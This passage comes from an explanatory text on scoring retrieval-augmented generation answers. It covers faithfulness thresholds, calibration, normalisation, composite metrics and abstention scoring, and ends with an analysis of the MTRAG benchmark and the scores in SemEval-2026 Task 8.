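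Sarmah and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels, setting limits 1.96 standard deviations either side of the average score. For Ragas, the limits were −0.35 and 1.22, but scores only range from 0 to 1, so no answer could fall outside them. Limits within that range would only have identified answers with unusual scores, which aren't necessarily unfaithful.

### Allowing for a small sample

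A cut-off that looks good on 100 labelled answers may do so only by chance. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured this risk for a different kind of threshold, one applied to a judge's confidence. They accepted the verdict of Jev, the low-cost judging model that DeepEval can call, only if its confidence reached the threshold. Otherwise they sent the item to GPT-6, which costs far more. They wanted the lowest threshold at which this combination would be at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6 alone.

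They compared two rules for choosing it. The point rule accepts a threshold if the measured loss on the labelled items is at most two points. The lower-bound rule also allows for sampling error:

d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

Here d is the average difference in accuracy between the combination and GPT-6, s is the standard deviation of that difference across items, and n is the number of items. Suppose that, out of 100 items, the combination gets two wrong that GPT-6 gets right, and both score the same on the other 98. Then d is −0.02 and s is about 0.14, so the left-hand side is −0.043. The threshold passes the point rule but fails the lower-bound rule.

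With about 100 labels, the point rule chose a threshold that lost more than two points about 45% of the time, compared with about 5% for the lower-bound rule. The lower-bound rule costs more to run because it sends more items to the expensive model. A team could apply the same idea to faithfulness by requiring the lower bound on its catch rate, not just the measured rate, to meet its target.

The right threshold also varied by task. Li and colleagues could stay within half a point of GPT-6 without escalating any general preference data, but they needed a threshold of 0.8 on a hallucination benchmark and 0.99 on a benchmark of difficult reasoning. At 0.99, 90% of the reasoning items went to GPT-6. In another test, they used 96 mixed items, only 32 of them from the reasoning benchmark, to choose a single threshold. That threshold gained 0.8 points on the preference data but lost 4.8 on reasoning.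 The uneven results of gpt-4o across the RAGBench datasets suggest that a single threshold for all subjects is just as risky in RAG.

Small changes to the question can also change the scores. Li and colleagues asked Jev the same two-way question as a choice between labels and as a yes-or-no question, and the probabilities differed by 0.055 on average, so an answer near the threshold could pass under one wording and fail under the other. *Dear Algo* (2026) argues that a validation result covers only the exact combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, settings and threshold that the team tested, so a high correlation with human ratings doesn't justify a new threshold.

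### Leaving doubtful answers undecided

A team can use two cut-offs instead of one and send the answers that score between them to a person. Conformal prediction can set these cut-offs. It gives each answer a set of possible labels ("faithful", "unfaithful" or both) and uses held-out labelled data to ensure the set contains the true label for a chosen share of answers. The guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the labelled ones.

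Sarmah and colleagues report the average size of these sets. Since no set was empty, the size shows how many answers received both labels and so remained undecided:

| Target for including the true label | Undecided, UpTrain | Undecided, Ragas | Undecided, DeepEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 24% | 64% |
| 90% | 63% | 62% | 64% |
| 99% | 68% | 100% | 84% |

They prefer this method to the others they tested because it keeps its guarantee. But at a target of 90%, people would have to check more than 60% of the answers, whichever tool is used. Since gpt-4o-mini is an old, low-cost model, better scores from a stronger one should reduce that share.

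The jump between 80% and 90% for UpTrain and Ragas happens because their scores are coarse. Under Ragas, an answer with three claims gets the same result whether the cut-off is 0.70 or 0.95. When Sarmah and colleagues aimed for 90% with UpTrain, they got 98%, because moving the cut-off past one common score changed the result for many answers at once.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to a discriminator's uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. If the uncertainty is too high, the discriminator searches the web for evidence, and if it is still too high, a person grades the answer. The method sets the uncertainty cut-off on a labelled sample so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the discriminator's verdicts stays below a chosen limit. For a fixed cut-off, a 5% limit with 95% confidence would require at least 59 labelled verdicts with no errors.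 The web search makes sense for grading correctness but not faithfulness, which depends only on the retrieved passages.

A limit on the overall error rate can also be too weak, because a discriminator that passes everything will meet it when unfaithful answers are rare. The shop should set separate limits for unfaithful answers passed and faithful answers blocked.

### What a pass rate hides

A pass rate ignores how far each answer is from the cut-off. Suppose two systems each give ten answers:

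| System | Scores | Mean | Pass rate at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ten at 0.79 | 0.79 | 0% |
| Second | five at 1.0, five at 0.4 | 0.70 | 50% |

The first system has the higher mean but a pass rate of 0%, which would rise to 100% if the cut-off were lowered to 0.79. The mean, however, doesn't show that half of the second system's answers are mostly unsupported. It helps to report both the mean and the pass rate, along with the pass rate at a slightly higher and a slightly lower cut-off.

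In *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026) split programming explanations into clauses and compared their embeddings with those of clauses from a textbook. They counted a clause as supported if its cosine similarity to a textbook clause was above 0.7. The six RAG systems they tested had median support rates of 22% to 40%, although their mean similarity was always above 60%.

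The support rate depended heavily on the cut-off. At cut-offs well below two thirds, even details that weren't in the textbook passed. At 0.9, the rate fell to nearly 0% because a clause had to use almost the same words as the book. Sovrano and Bacchelli justify 0.7 by assuming that a clause's subject, verb and object each contribute a third of the similarity. Embedding similarity doesn't divide that evenly, and the paper reports no test of the cut-off against human labels. The low support rates may therefore partly reflect a strict cut-off.

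The cut-off also made an improvement look larger. When the systems searched for background questions as well as the user's question, mean similarity rose by 5% on average, in relative terms, while the support rate rose by 34%. Many clauses must have moved from just below 0.7 to just above it. Readers who saw only one of these figures could form very different views of the new method depending on which one it was.

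### Why 0.80 has no common meaning

Exact match, cosine similarity and pass rates usually lie between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.80 means something different for each:

| Metric | What an average of 0.80 means |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 80% of answers equal an accepted string |
| Faithfulness | on average, the context supports 80% of an answer's claims |
| Pass rate at a cut-off of 0.80 | 80% of answers have a faithfulness of at least 0.80 |
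| Cosine similarity | roughly, the answer's vector and the reference's vector are about 37 degrees apart |

The first three scores are proportions of different countable things, and cosine similarity is not a proportion. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which proposes voting rules for benchmarks, points out that averaging metrics assumes they are all of the same kind.

Metrics also differ in their lowest realistic score. A wrong answer gets 0 on exact match, but an unrelated answer can get a high BERTScore. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five small language models and 11,528 Reddit questions. It compared each model's answers with people's replies to the same question, then paired every question with an answer to a different question as a baseline.

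| Metric | Real answers, range of the five models | Answers to the wrong question |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.853 to 0.866 | 0.842 |
| BERTScore F1, rescaled | 0.198 to 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.286 to 0.292 | 0.047 |

A BERTScore of 0.86 is less than two points above the score for a reply to the wrong question, while a cosine of 0.29 is far above its baseline, even though the first looks excellent and the second looks poor. The cosines are low partly because Krishnappa and colleagues averaged them over all replies, including jokes and opposing opinions, but took the best match for BERTScore. A different embedding model or averaging method would have a different baseline, so a cut-off or range from one study won't necessarily suit another.

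### BERTScore's baseline rescaling

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced BERTScore, noticed that its scores fall in a narrow range and added a correction:

rescaled score = (R − b) / (1 − b)

R is the raw score and b is a baseline, the average score of one million pairs of random sentences from the web. A pair that scores no better than random sentences gets about 0, and a perfect match still gets 1.

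The figures from Krishnappa and colleagues imply that b was about 0.817 in their study. Rescaling lowered the best model's BERTScore F1 from 0.866 to 0.266 and the worst model's from 0.853 to 0.198. The gap grew from about 1.3 points to 6.8, because dividing by 1 − b multiplies every difference by about 5.5.

Rescaling can't change which model has the higher BERTScore, and Zhang and colleagues intended it only to make the scores easier to read. But rescaling can change a ranking when someone averages BERTScore with other metrics, because a difference of one raw point becomes 5.5 points.

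The standard baseline may also be too low for a particular task. Answers to the wrong question scored 0.138 after rescaling rather than 0, partly because each answer was compared with many replies and the best match counted. A team can measure its own baseline without new labels by shuffling its answers among its questions and scoring them again.

### How spread sets a metric's weight

In a plain mean, a metric influences the ranking only as far as its scores differ between systems. The HELM Long Context leaderboard from Stanford CRFM (2025), a research centre at Stanford University, gives a clear example. It averages five scores, each with a nominal weight of one fifth. The last column divides each metric's range by five to show how much it could move the mean:

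| Task and metric | Range across 11 models | Largest effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, string match | 0.35 to 0.70 | 0.070 |
| Single-step questions, string match | 0.56 to 0.88 | 0.064 |
| Multiple choice, exact match | 0.72 to 0.97 | 0.050 |
| Finding earlier text in a conversation, string similarity | 0.099 to 0.256 | 0.031 |
| Summaries of novels, ROUGE-L | 0.110 to 0.176 | 0.013 |

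ROUGE-L had less than a fifth of the influence of the first metric. Llama 4 Scout had the best ROUGE-L score but came eighth overall. Removing ROUGE-L would not change the order of the 11 models, so the summarisation task contributed almost nothing to the ranking.

Rescaling every metric to the same range would give summaries more influence. Doing this with the published scores moves Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite from seventh place to sixth, ahead of Amazon Nova Premier. The better order depends on how much summarisation matters to the reader.

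Stretching a metric's narrow range of scores to give it more influence can also amplify noise. In the study of Reddit answers, the five models' average cos
ine similarities ranged from 0.286 to 0.292, and the differences were negligible compared with the variation between answers. If the averages were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they would become 0, 0.14, 0.32, 0.61 and 1.

A metric with a wide range doesn't necessarily measure quality either. BERTScore precision separated the models best, with a largest gap of 0.63 standard deviations, but that gap fell to 0.09 after Krishnappa and colleagues adjusted for answer length.

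Rescaling scores changes their relative weights, so it may change a close ranking. *BenchScope* (2026) tried 10,000 random sets of weights on a leaderboard with six benchmarks. The leader changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights were kept closer to equal, the leader still changed in 19% of trials.

### Four ways to rescale

Rescaling scores so that they can be compared or combined is called normalisation (not to be confused with tidying strings for exact match). These four methods need no human labels:

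- Min–max scaling computes (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest), using the lowest and highest scores among the systems in the comparison.
- A z-score is (x − mean) / standard deviation, so it shows how many standard deviations a system is above or below the average.
- Ranks keep only the order. One version is the share of rival systems that a system beats, with a tie counting as half.
- Fixed anchors use the min–max formula, but the team chooses the bottom and top of the range in advance.

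Take two invented systems, S1 and S2, and a poor third system, S3, that the team may or may not include:

| System | Exact match | Cosine | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| S2 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| S3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

S2 is better on exact match, and S1 is better on the other two. The next table averages the three metrics after each kind of rescaling, and its last two columns show the winner of each comparison. The anchors rescale only cosine, mapping 0.80 to 0 and 0.90 to 1.

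| Method | S1 and S2 alone | S1 and S2 when S3 is included | Winner without S3 | Winner with S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.727 and 0.730 | 0.727 and 0.730 | S2 | S2 |
| Min–max | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.92 | S1 | S2 |
| z-score | 0.33 and −0.33 | 0.33 and 0.85 | S1 | S2 |
| Rank | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.75 and 0.67 | S1 | S1 |
| Fixed anchors | 0.70 and 0.58 | 0.70 and 0.58 | S1 | S1 |

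S2 has a slightly higher plain mean, because its lead of 0.15 on exact match outweighs S1's leads of 0.04 on cosine and 0.10 on faithfulness. With the anchors, S1's lead on cosine grows to 0.40, which puts S1 ahead overall.

Min–max scaling is the least stable method here. With only two systems, the better one gets 1 and the other gets 0 on every metric, however small the gap, so S1 wins by two metrics to one. Adding S3 widens the ranges for cosine and faithfulness but not for exact match, where it ties with S1. S2's cosine becomes (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.88 − 0.40) = 0.92 and its faithfulness becomes 0.83, while S1 still gets 0 on exact match. S2 now wins easily, although the answers from S1 and S2 haven't changed.

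The z-scores reverse for much the same reason. S3 increases the standard deviations of cosine and faithfulness, which shrinks S1's leads. A team that prefers z-scores can avoid this by computing the mean and standard deviation from a fixed set of earlier results and using them for every later comparison.

### What ranks keep and lose

Ranks don't depend on a metric's scale, so they are convenient for combining exact match with cosine similarity. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to combine ranks across tasks. The Borda count, used by the MTEB leaderboard, gives the last of n systems 0 points on each task, the next 1 point and so on up to n − 1 for the first. The mean win rate, used by HELM, averages the share of other systems that a system outperforms on each task. Both methods produce the same order if there are no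 ties.

Ranks are also harder to manipulate. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On one suite of 24 tasks, the median was 22 tasks under the mean win rate and 13 under an ordinary mean. A few very large gains can greatly raise a model's ordinary mean, but its rank on each task can't go higher than first.

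That same property is a weakness for a team choosing between versions of its own system. A lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 0.50, so random differences in one metric can cancel a serious decline in another. Ranks also can't show whether any of the systems is good enough to use.

Adding a system can also change a comparison based on ranks, although it didn't for S1 and S2. *Better than Average* (2021) gives an example using a method that estimates each system's strength from its wins over the others. If system A scores 1, 2, 3 on three test items and system B scores 2, 3, 1, B wins two of the three comparisons. The paper reports that adding a system C makes all three equal in estimated strength. The scores it gives for C (3, 2, 1) would still leave B ahead, but 3, 1, 2 would make the three equal, because B then beats A, A beats C and C beats B.

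The paper connects this to Arrow's theorem in voting theory. With three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, keep the order of two options independent of the others and avoid letting a single voter decide everything. The paper found no such reversals in its data when there were more than ten test items.

### Choosing fixed anchors

Fixed anchors keep the comparison between S1 and S2 the same whichever other systems are included, but the team has to justify the range it chooses. The cosine range of 0.80 to 0.90 is very narrow, but S1 would still win with any range less than 0.80 wide. S2 has a net lead of 0.05 on the other two metrics, and rescaling by any such range makes S1's cosine lead of 0.04 larger than that. A team can do this check in a few minutes. If a small change in the anchors reverses the ranking, the systems are too close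 for the composite to separate.

A shuffled set of answers gives a reasonable bottom anchor. For the top anchor, the team can have a second person answer a sample of the questions, then score those answers against the references. That score may be well below 1, as it was for exact match on SQuAD.

Scores can fall outside the anchors. With anchors of 0.80 and 0.90, S3's cosine of 0.40 would become −4.0 and outweigh its other scores. Cutting such values off at 0 or 1 prevents this but hides differences beyond the anchors. If many scores need cutting off, the anchors are too close together.

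Min–max scaling and z-scores are most useful for exploring a fixed set of results, for example in a chart of all the systems a team has tested. Fixed anchors are usually better for a score that the team will track across releases.

### Calibrating scores to human labels

Unlike anchors, calibration turns each score into an estimate of how often people accept answers with that score. A calibrated 0.80 for correctness means that people accept about 80% of such answers.

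For exact match, the estimate takes two numbers. In the study of wordy answers by Adlakha and colleagues, people accepted more than 99% of the answers that matched exactly and, by the published figures, about 76% of those that didn't. Applying these rates to S1, with 40% exact matches, gives

0.40 × 0.995 + 0.60 × 0.76 = 0.85

The same calculation gives 0.89 for S2. The gap between the systems shrinks from 0.15 on exact match to about 0.04, because most answers that fail exact match are still correct. Even this gap may be misleading if S2 simply writes shorter answers than S1. More of S1's non-matching answers would then be correct but wordy, so the 76% would be too low for S1 and too high for S2. Labelling some answers from each system shows whether the same rates fit both.

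Graded scores need a curve. The usual choice is logistic regression, also called Platt scaling when it is used for this purpose:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x))

Here x is the raw score, P is the estimated probability that people would accept the answer, and β₀ and β₁ are fitted to the labelled data. As x increases, this curve can only rise or only fall. Sarmah and colleagues found that more flexible curves worked better for DeepEval, whose scores became a less reliable sign of faithfulness as they approached 1. A more flexible curve needs more labels, because with too few it can fit noise in the sample.

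The team should calibrate each answer's score and then average the results. Applying the calibration curve to a system's average score generally gives a different number, because the curve isn't a straight line.

Calibration also simplifies the choice of a cut-off. If p is the probability that an answer is faithful, passing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of an unfaithful answer, and blocking it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a lost good answer. Passing is cheaper when

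p > cost of passing an unfaithful answer / (that cost + cost of blocking a faithful one)

With weights of 5 and 1 for the two kinds of error, the cut-off is 5/6, or 0.83. This cut-off works only if the scores are calibrated probabilities. In the sample of ten answers, two had a raw score of 0.85, and only one of them was faithful.

Language models' own probabilities need calibrating too, and a correction that works on one task may do harm on another. Li and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a number T. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them away from it. They fitted T separately for three benchmarks and then tested it on new items, using a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

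| Benchmark | Fitted T | A probability of 0.90 becomes | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (hallucination) | 4.45 | 0.62 | 0.496 | 0.304 |
| JudgeBench (difficult reasoning) | 2.15 | 0.74 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
| RewardBench (general preference) | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.192 | 0.216 |

The correction helped on one benchmark and made results slightly worse on two, even though each benchmark had its own T. Li and colleagues blame the small samples used for fitting. If a calibration doesn't help on held-out answers, it is better to keep the raw scores.

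Well-calibrated scores can be on the same scale but measure different things. If an answer has a 0.85 probability of being correct and a 0.85 probability of being faithful, a shop may still care much more about one than the other. Calibration can't determine how much correctness the shop should give up for a gain in faithfulness.

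## Combining the scores into one

Any rule for combining scores sets how much correctness a team will give up for a gain in faithfulness, even if nobody chose the rule with that in mind. The rule matters when comparing systems S1 and S2 from the previous section, because each did better on different metrics. S1 scored higher on cosine similarity (0.88 against 0.84) and faithfulness (0.90 against 0.80), while S2 scored higher on exact match (0.55 against 0.40).

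| Rule | S1 | S2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.727 | 0.730 | S2 |
| Weighted mean, half the weight on faithfulness | 0.770 | 0.748 | S1 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.63 | 0.70 | S2 |
| Minimum faithfulness of 0.85, then plain mean | 0.727 | fails | S1 |

### Weighted means, harmonic means and gates

A weighted mean multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. Using one assumes that a given gain in one score always makes up for a given loss in another. With half the weight on faithfulness and a quarter on each of the others, a loss of 0.10 in faithfulness cancels a gain of 0.20 in exact match, whether faithfulness started at 0.95 or 0.40. S1 and S2 are so close that cutting the weight on exact match from 33% to 31%, and splitting the rest evenly between the other scores, puts S1 ahead.

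The harmonic mean of n scores is

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

The harmonic mean, H, gives the most weight to the lowest score. Raising one of n scores, x, by a small amount raises H by about H² / (n × x²) times that amount. For S1, an extra point of exact match adds about 0.83 points to the harmonic mean, and an extra point of faithfulness adds about 0.16. This weighting makes sense for precision and recall, which are both proportions and both needed for a good answer. It makes less sense when a score is low only because of its scale. If the team rescales cosine with the earlier anchors of 0.80 and 0.90, S1 wins on the harmonic mean too, by 0.62 to 0.54. The harmonic mean also needs scores with a meaningful zero, so it can't combine z-scores, which may be negative.

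A gate sets a minimum for one score and fails anything below it, whatever the other scores are. It suits requirements that a team would never give up for better scores elsewhere. FACTS Grounding's eligibility check applies a gate to each answer. The result depends heavily on the minimum. With a faithfulness minimum of 0.85, only S1 passes. At 0.75 both systems pass, and at 0.95 neither does.

Applying gates to single answers requires the scores for each answer, because averages don't show how failures overlap. If 80% of a system's answers are correct and 80% are faithful, anywhere from 60% to 80% could be both. Grading errors also build up across gates, as they do across claims. If three gates each wrongly fail 10% of good answers and their errors are independent, only about 73% of good answers pass all three.

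### Harmonic means of single answers

A team can average each metric over all answers and then combine the averages, or combine the scores for each answer and then average the results. Both orders give the same number with a weighted mean if every answer has a score for every metric, but they can differ widely with a harmonic mean.

A harmonic mean is 0 if any of its scores is 0, as exact match often is for a single answer. The formula divides by zero in that case, but the mean approaches 0 as the score does. Answer A to the headphones question, "You have 14 days to return opened headphones", is correct and fully faithful, but it fails exact match. Its harmonic mean is therefore 0, the same as for the wrong answer B.

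For S1, 60% of answers would score 0 in this way, so its average could not exceed 0.40 even if every answer were perfectly faithful. S2's limit would be 0.55. The composite would be little more than exact match with small deductions. A team that wants a harmonic mean for each answer should use a correctness score that gives partial credit. It should still expect zeros from faithfulness, since an answer with one unsupported claim scores 0.

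### Ragas's answer correctness

Ragas offers a ready-made composite called answer correctness, which is a weighted mean for single answers. A language model splits the answer and the reference into statements and counts those in both (TP), those only in the answer (FP) and those only in the reference (FN). The factual part of the score is

F1 = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN))

By default, this F1 has a weight of 75%, and the embedding similarity between the answer and the reference has the other 25%. Here are the results for the headphones answers, with invented but plausible similarities:

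| Answer | Factual F1 | Cosine similarity | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| C (right, with an extra claim about refunds) | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| B (wrong: "30 days.") | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| "The passages don't give a return period." | 0 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Answer B gets 0.20 although nothing in it is right, because embeddings hardly distinguish "30 days" from "14 days". Most wrong answers are on the right subject, so in practice they usually score well above 0. A system that gave answer A half the time and answer B the other half would average 0.58, which a reader could easily take to mean that 58% of its answers were correct.

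The last row is a bigger problem because the system correctly reported that it found nothing, yet it scores lower than one that misled the customer. Setting the similarity weight to 0 makes the two scores equal, but the system that misled the customer should arguably score lower.

### Exact match first, then a discriminator

A cascade applies its metrics in sequence instead of averaging them. It starts with a test that takes little compute and runs a more compute-intensive one only on the answers that the first can't settle. For example, *CRAG* (2024), a question-answering benchmark from Meta, counts an answer as accurate if it exactly matches the reference. A language model then sorts the other answers into accurate, incorrect and missing (no answer given).

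This assumes that the first test almost never passes a wrong answer. Exact match meets that condition, since it accepted only one of the 239 wrong answers in the study of wordy answers by Adlakha and colleagues. But it accepted only 22% of the right ones, so a cascade would have avoided about 18% of the discriminator calls. It would avoid more for systems that give terse answers.

*SAGE-QA* (2026) applies a cascade to 10,000 items from SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions. Answers that pass string matching keep their credit. The judge rescores the failed ones for equivalence to the reference, and its score replaces the string score, so no answer earns credit twice. In a separate request that omits the reference, the judge checks whether the passage supports the answer. The method identifies abstentions before it normalises the text. Normalisation deletes articles, so the answer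 "A" to a question about vitamins would otherwise become empty and look like an abstention.

*You Only Pass Once* (2026) describes an optional variant that uses less computation by sending an answer for a second check only if its token F1 is between 0.2 and 0.5. That range would miss two of the headphones answers, the correct "Two weeks." (F1 of 0) and the incorrect "30 days." (F1 of exactly 0.5). The paper's main results use a simpler rule that accepts any answer with an F1 of at least 0.5, which would count "30 days." as correct.

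A cascade can also favour brief answers, because more of them match exactly and skip the discriminator. Suppose two systems are each right 80% of the time, and the discriminator wrongly fails 10% of the right answers it checks. If 40% of the first system's answers match exactly, another 40% are right but go to the discriminator, so the system scores 76%. If the second system's answers are briefer and 55% match exactly, only another 25% are right but go to the discriminator, so it scores 77.5%.

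### The price of a wrong answer

*CRAG* gives 1 point for an accurate answer, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one. The average, called truthfulness, equals the share of accurate answers minus the share of incorrect ones. Abstaining therefore scores higher than answering incorrectly, unlike in Ragas's composite.

The penalty of 1 is also a weight, and changing it can change the winner. *KERAG* (2025), which introduces a question-answering system of the same name, reports all three shares on *CRAG*'s questions. The last two columns subtract one and three points for each incorrect answer:

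| System | Accurate | Incorrect | Missing | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KERAG | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| apex | 65.2% | 19.4% | 15.4% | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| db3 | 51.0% | 17.3% | 31.7% | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o with a search tool | 36.2% | 4.7% | 59.2% | 0.32 | 0.22 |

KERAG answers twice as many questions correctly as GPT-4o but gives four times as many wrong answers. If each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses λ points, GPT-4o scores higher once λ exceeds about 2.4. A shop answering questions about return periods might accept a penalty of 1, but a hospital probably wouldn't. A system should answer only if its chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

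*You Only Pass Once* gives 1 point for a matching answer to an answerable question and 1 point for abstaining on an unanswerable one. Everything else gets 0, so a wrong answer to an answerable question scores the same as an unnecessary abstention. Half of the 2,000 test questions in each dataset are unanswerable, so a system that always abstained would score 0.50, compared with 0 under *CRAG*'s rule. A composite that credits abstentions is hard to interpret without knowing the share of unanswerable questions.

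### The three MTRAG metrics

*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) combines abstention scoring with several quality metrics. The benchmark, from IBM Research, has 110 conversations that people wrote by talking to a live RAG system and correcting its replies. These yield 842 tasks, each of which is to write the next reply in a conversation. The documents are Wikipedia articles, finance forum posts, government web pages and technical documentation.

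Each reply gets three scores:

- The overlap score (RB_alg) is a harmonic mean of three measures. BERTScore recall and ROUGE-L compare the reply with a reference answer, and BERTScore precision compares it with the passages.
- The discriminator score (RB_llm) comes from four language models, which see the reference and the passages and rate the reply from 1 to 10 for faithfulness, appropriateness and completeness. The median counts.
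- The faithfulness score (RL_F) is the Ragas measure.

Faithfulness therefore affects all three scores, one through the comparison with the passages, one through the discriminator's instructions and one directly, so weighting the scores equally doesn't give each quality equal weight.

None of the three scores handles abstentions properly, because "I do not have specific information" shares few words with any passage. Katsis and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o-mini decide first whether a reply abstains, which it does with more than 97% accuracy. The rule in this table then applies to each of the three scores:

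| Question | Reply answers at least in part | Reply abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, fully or in part | the metric's own score | 0 |
| Unanswerable | 0 | 1 |

The correction makes a large difference on the 55 unanswerable questions they checked:

| Replies from | Faithfulness before | Discriminator before | Overlap before | All three after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (the reference answers) | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
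| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Before the correction, people's abstentions received lower faithfulness scores than the models' replies, and the discriminator gave the models 0.66 and 0.69 on questions they should mostly have declined. After the correction, the three scores are identical because each is the share of replies that were abstentions. The models abstained on about 11 of the 55 questions.

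The rule also gives unnecessary abstentions a 0, the same score as an invented answer to an unanswerable question. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on 44% of the unanswerable questions, more than twice as often as the 405B model. But it also abstained too often when the passages contained the answer, and its overall scores were lower.

### Which metrics match people's preferences

Katsis and colleagues then checked the metrics against people. For 159 tasks, three annotators each compared replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and the reference, without knowing which was which, and also rated them for faithfulness, appropriateness, naturalness and completeness. These are the rank correlations between each metric and the share of comparisons a reply won:

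| Metric | Correlation with preference |
|---|---|
| Discriminator score | 0.33 |
| Overlap score | 0.24 |
| Faithfulness score | 0.01 |
| Ragas answer relevance | −0.03 |
| General-purpose discriminator without a reference | −0.17 |

The faithfulness score did correlate with the annotators' faithfulness ratings, so the 0.01 doesn't mean that the score is broken. A reader choosing between two replies may care more about completeness, or may not notice a small unsupported detail. Both models also averaged 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness, which left little difference in faithfulness to influence preferences. A composite based on preferences alone would not have included faithfulness, but adding it is reasonable for a shop whose customers can't check the returns policy themselves.

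In the same study's results, the ranking of two models depends on how the scores are combined. On the answerable questions, GPT-4o scored 0.80 for faithfulness, 0.80 from the discriminators and 0.46 for overlap. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.78, 0.78 and 0.49. GPT-4o has the higher plain mean, 0.687 to 0.683, but Llama has the higher harmonic mean, 0.651 to 0.642. The annotators had no clear favourite, with win rates of 47.8% and 47.4%.

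### SemEval-2026 Task 8

The benchmark became a competition at SemEval, a yearly series of shared tasks in language processing. The competition ranks generated answers by the harmonic mean of the three scores, according to IBM's *MTRAGEval* page, which also warns that small differences in score can produce large differences in rank. In a trial ranking with retrieved passages, seven models between second and sixth place were within 0.02 of each other.

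Two entries in Task C, where systems had to find their own passages, show how the harmonic mean affects uneven scores: *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Elchafei, Emam and colleagues, 2026) and *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026).

| Entry | Overlap | Faithfulness | Discriminator | Plain mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elchafei and colleagues | 0.249 | 0.270 | 0.651 | 0.390 | 0.324 |
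| Meng and Ilvovsky | 0.384 | 0.729 | 0.598 | 0.570 | 0.531 |

Elchafei and colleagues had the better discriminator score, but it could do little to raise their composite score. At their scores, an extra point from the discriminators would have added about 0.08 points to the composite, compared with 0.57 for an extra point of overlap. The organisers presumably intended this penalty for poor faithfulness.

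The harmonic mean worked less sensibly for Meng and Ilvovsky, who came 15th of 29. Overlap was their lowest score, so an extra point of overlap raised their combined score 3.6 times as much as an extra point of faithfulness. Overlap scores are low for nearly everyone. GPT-4o's was 0.46 in the human evaluation, even though annotators rated its replies almost as highly as the references. The overlap metric therefore has the most influence on the harmonic mean because of its scale, although it mostly measures wording. Rescaling overlap first, so that a good human paraphrase would get the top score, would have reduced this effect.

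### How the winning team chose its answers

*RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the Novosibirsk State University system that beat 25 other teams in Task B. Systems in this task received the relevant passages and only had to write the reply. The winning system had seven language models each write a candidate reply, used GPT-4o-mini to rate every candidate for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and submitted the highest-rated one. Its official score was 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the organisers' best baseline.

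The team had measured 0.82 with its own grader. A drop is to be expected when the same model chooses the answers and then grades them, because some answers win through the grader's mistakes. The separate scores suggest that this explains only a small part of the drop:

| Score | Team's own test | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Discriminator | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Faithfulness | 0.98 | 0.93 |
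| Harmonic mean | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Replacing only the overlap score with its official value would lower the harmonic mean to 0.79, even without the five-point fall in faithfulness. The overlap formula involves no language model judge, so the overlap score probably changed because the two tests detected abstentions differently or included different questions. Bondarenko and colleagues don't explain the change.

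On answerable questions, picking replies by GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness rating instead of at random raised the faithfulness score from 0.922 to 0.998 but the harmonic mean only from 0.760 to 0.785. The best single model, GLM-4.6, reached a harmonic mean of 0.782 with examples in its prompt, so using six other models and a grader added only 0.003 on these questions. Bondarenko and colleagues also acknowledge that any team could compute the faithfulness score on the test questions before submitting and keep the highest-scoring replies, because the score needs no reference answer.

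A larger part of the result came from the team's decision to replace the model's reply to each unanswerable question with "I don't have an answer". All 97 such questions in the test had an empty context, so a program could recognise them without reading the question. The fixed reply earned 1.00 on all three scores and contributed 0.23 of the 0.78. The entry's score on the other questions was about 0.71, calculated from the published figures.

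The shortcut of adding a fixed sentence affects the composite score more than most differences between models do. Without it, Qwen2.5-32B abstained on only 24% of the unanswerable questions and had a composite of 0.61. Adding the sentence would have raised the composite to about 0.75, level with GLM-4.6, which did have it.

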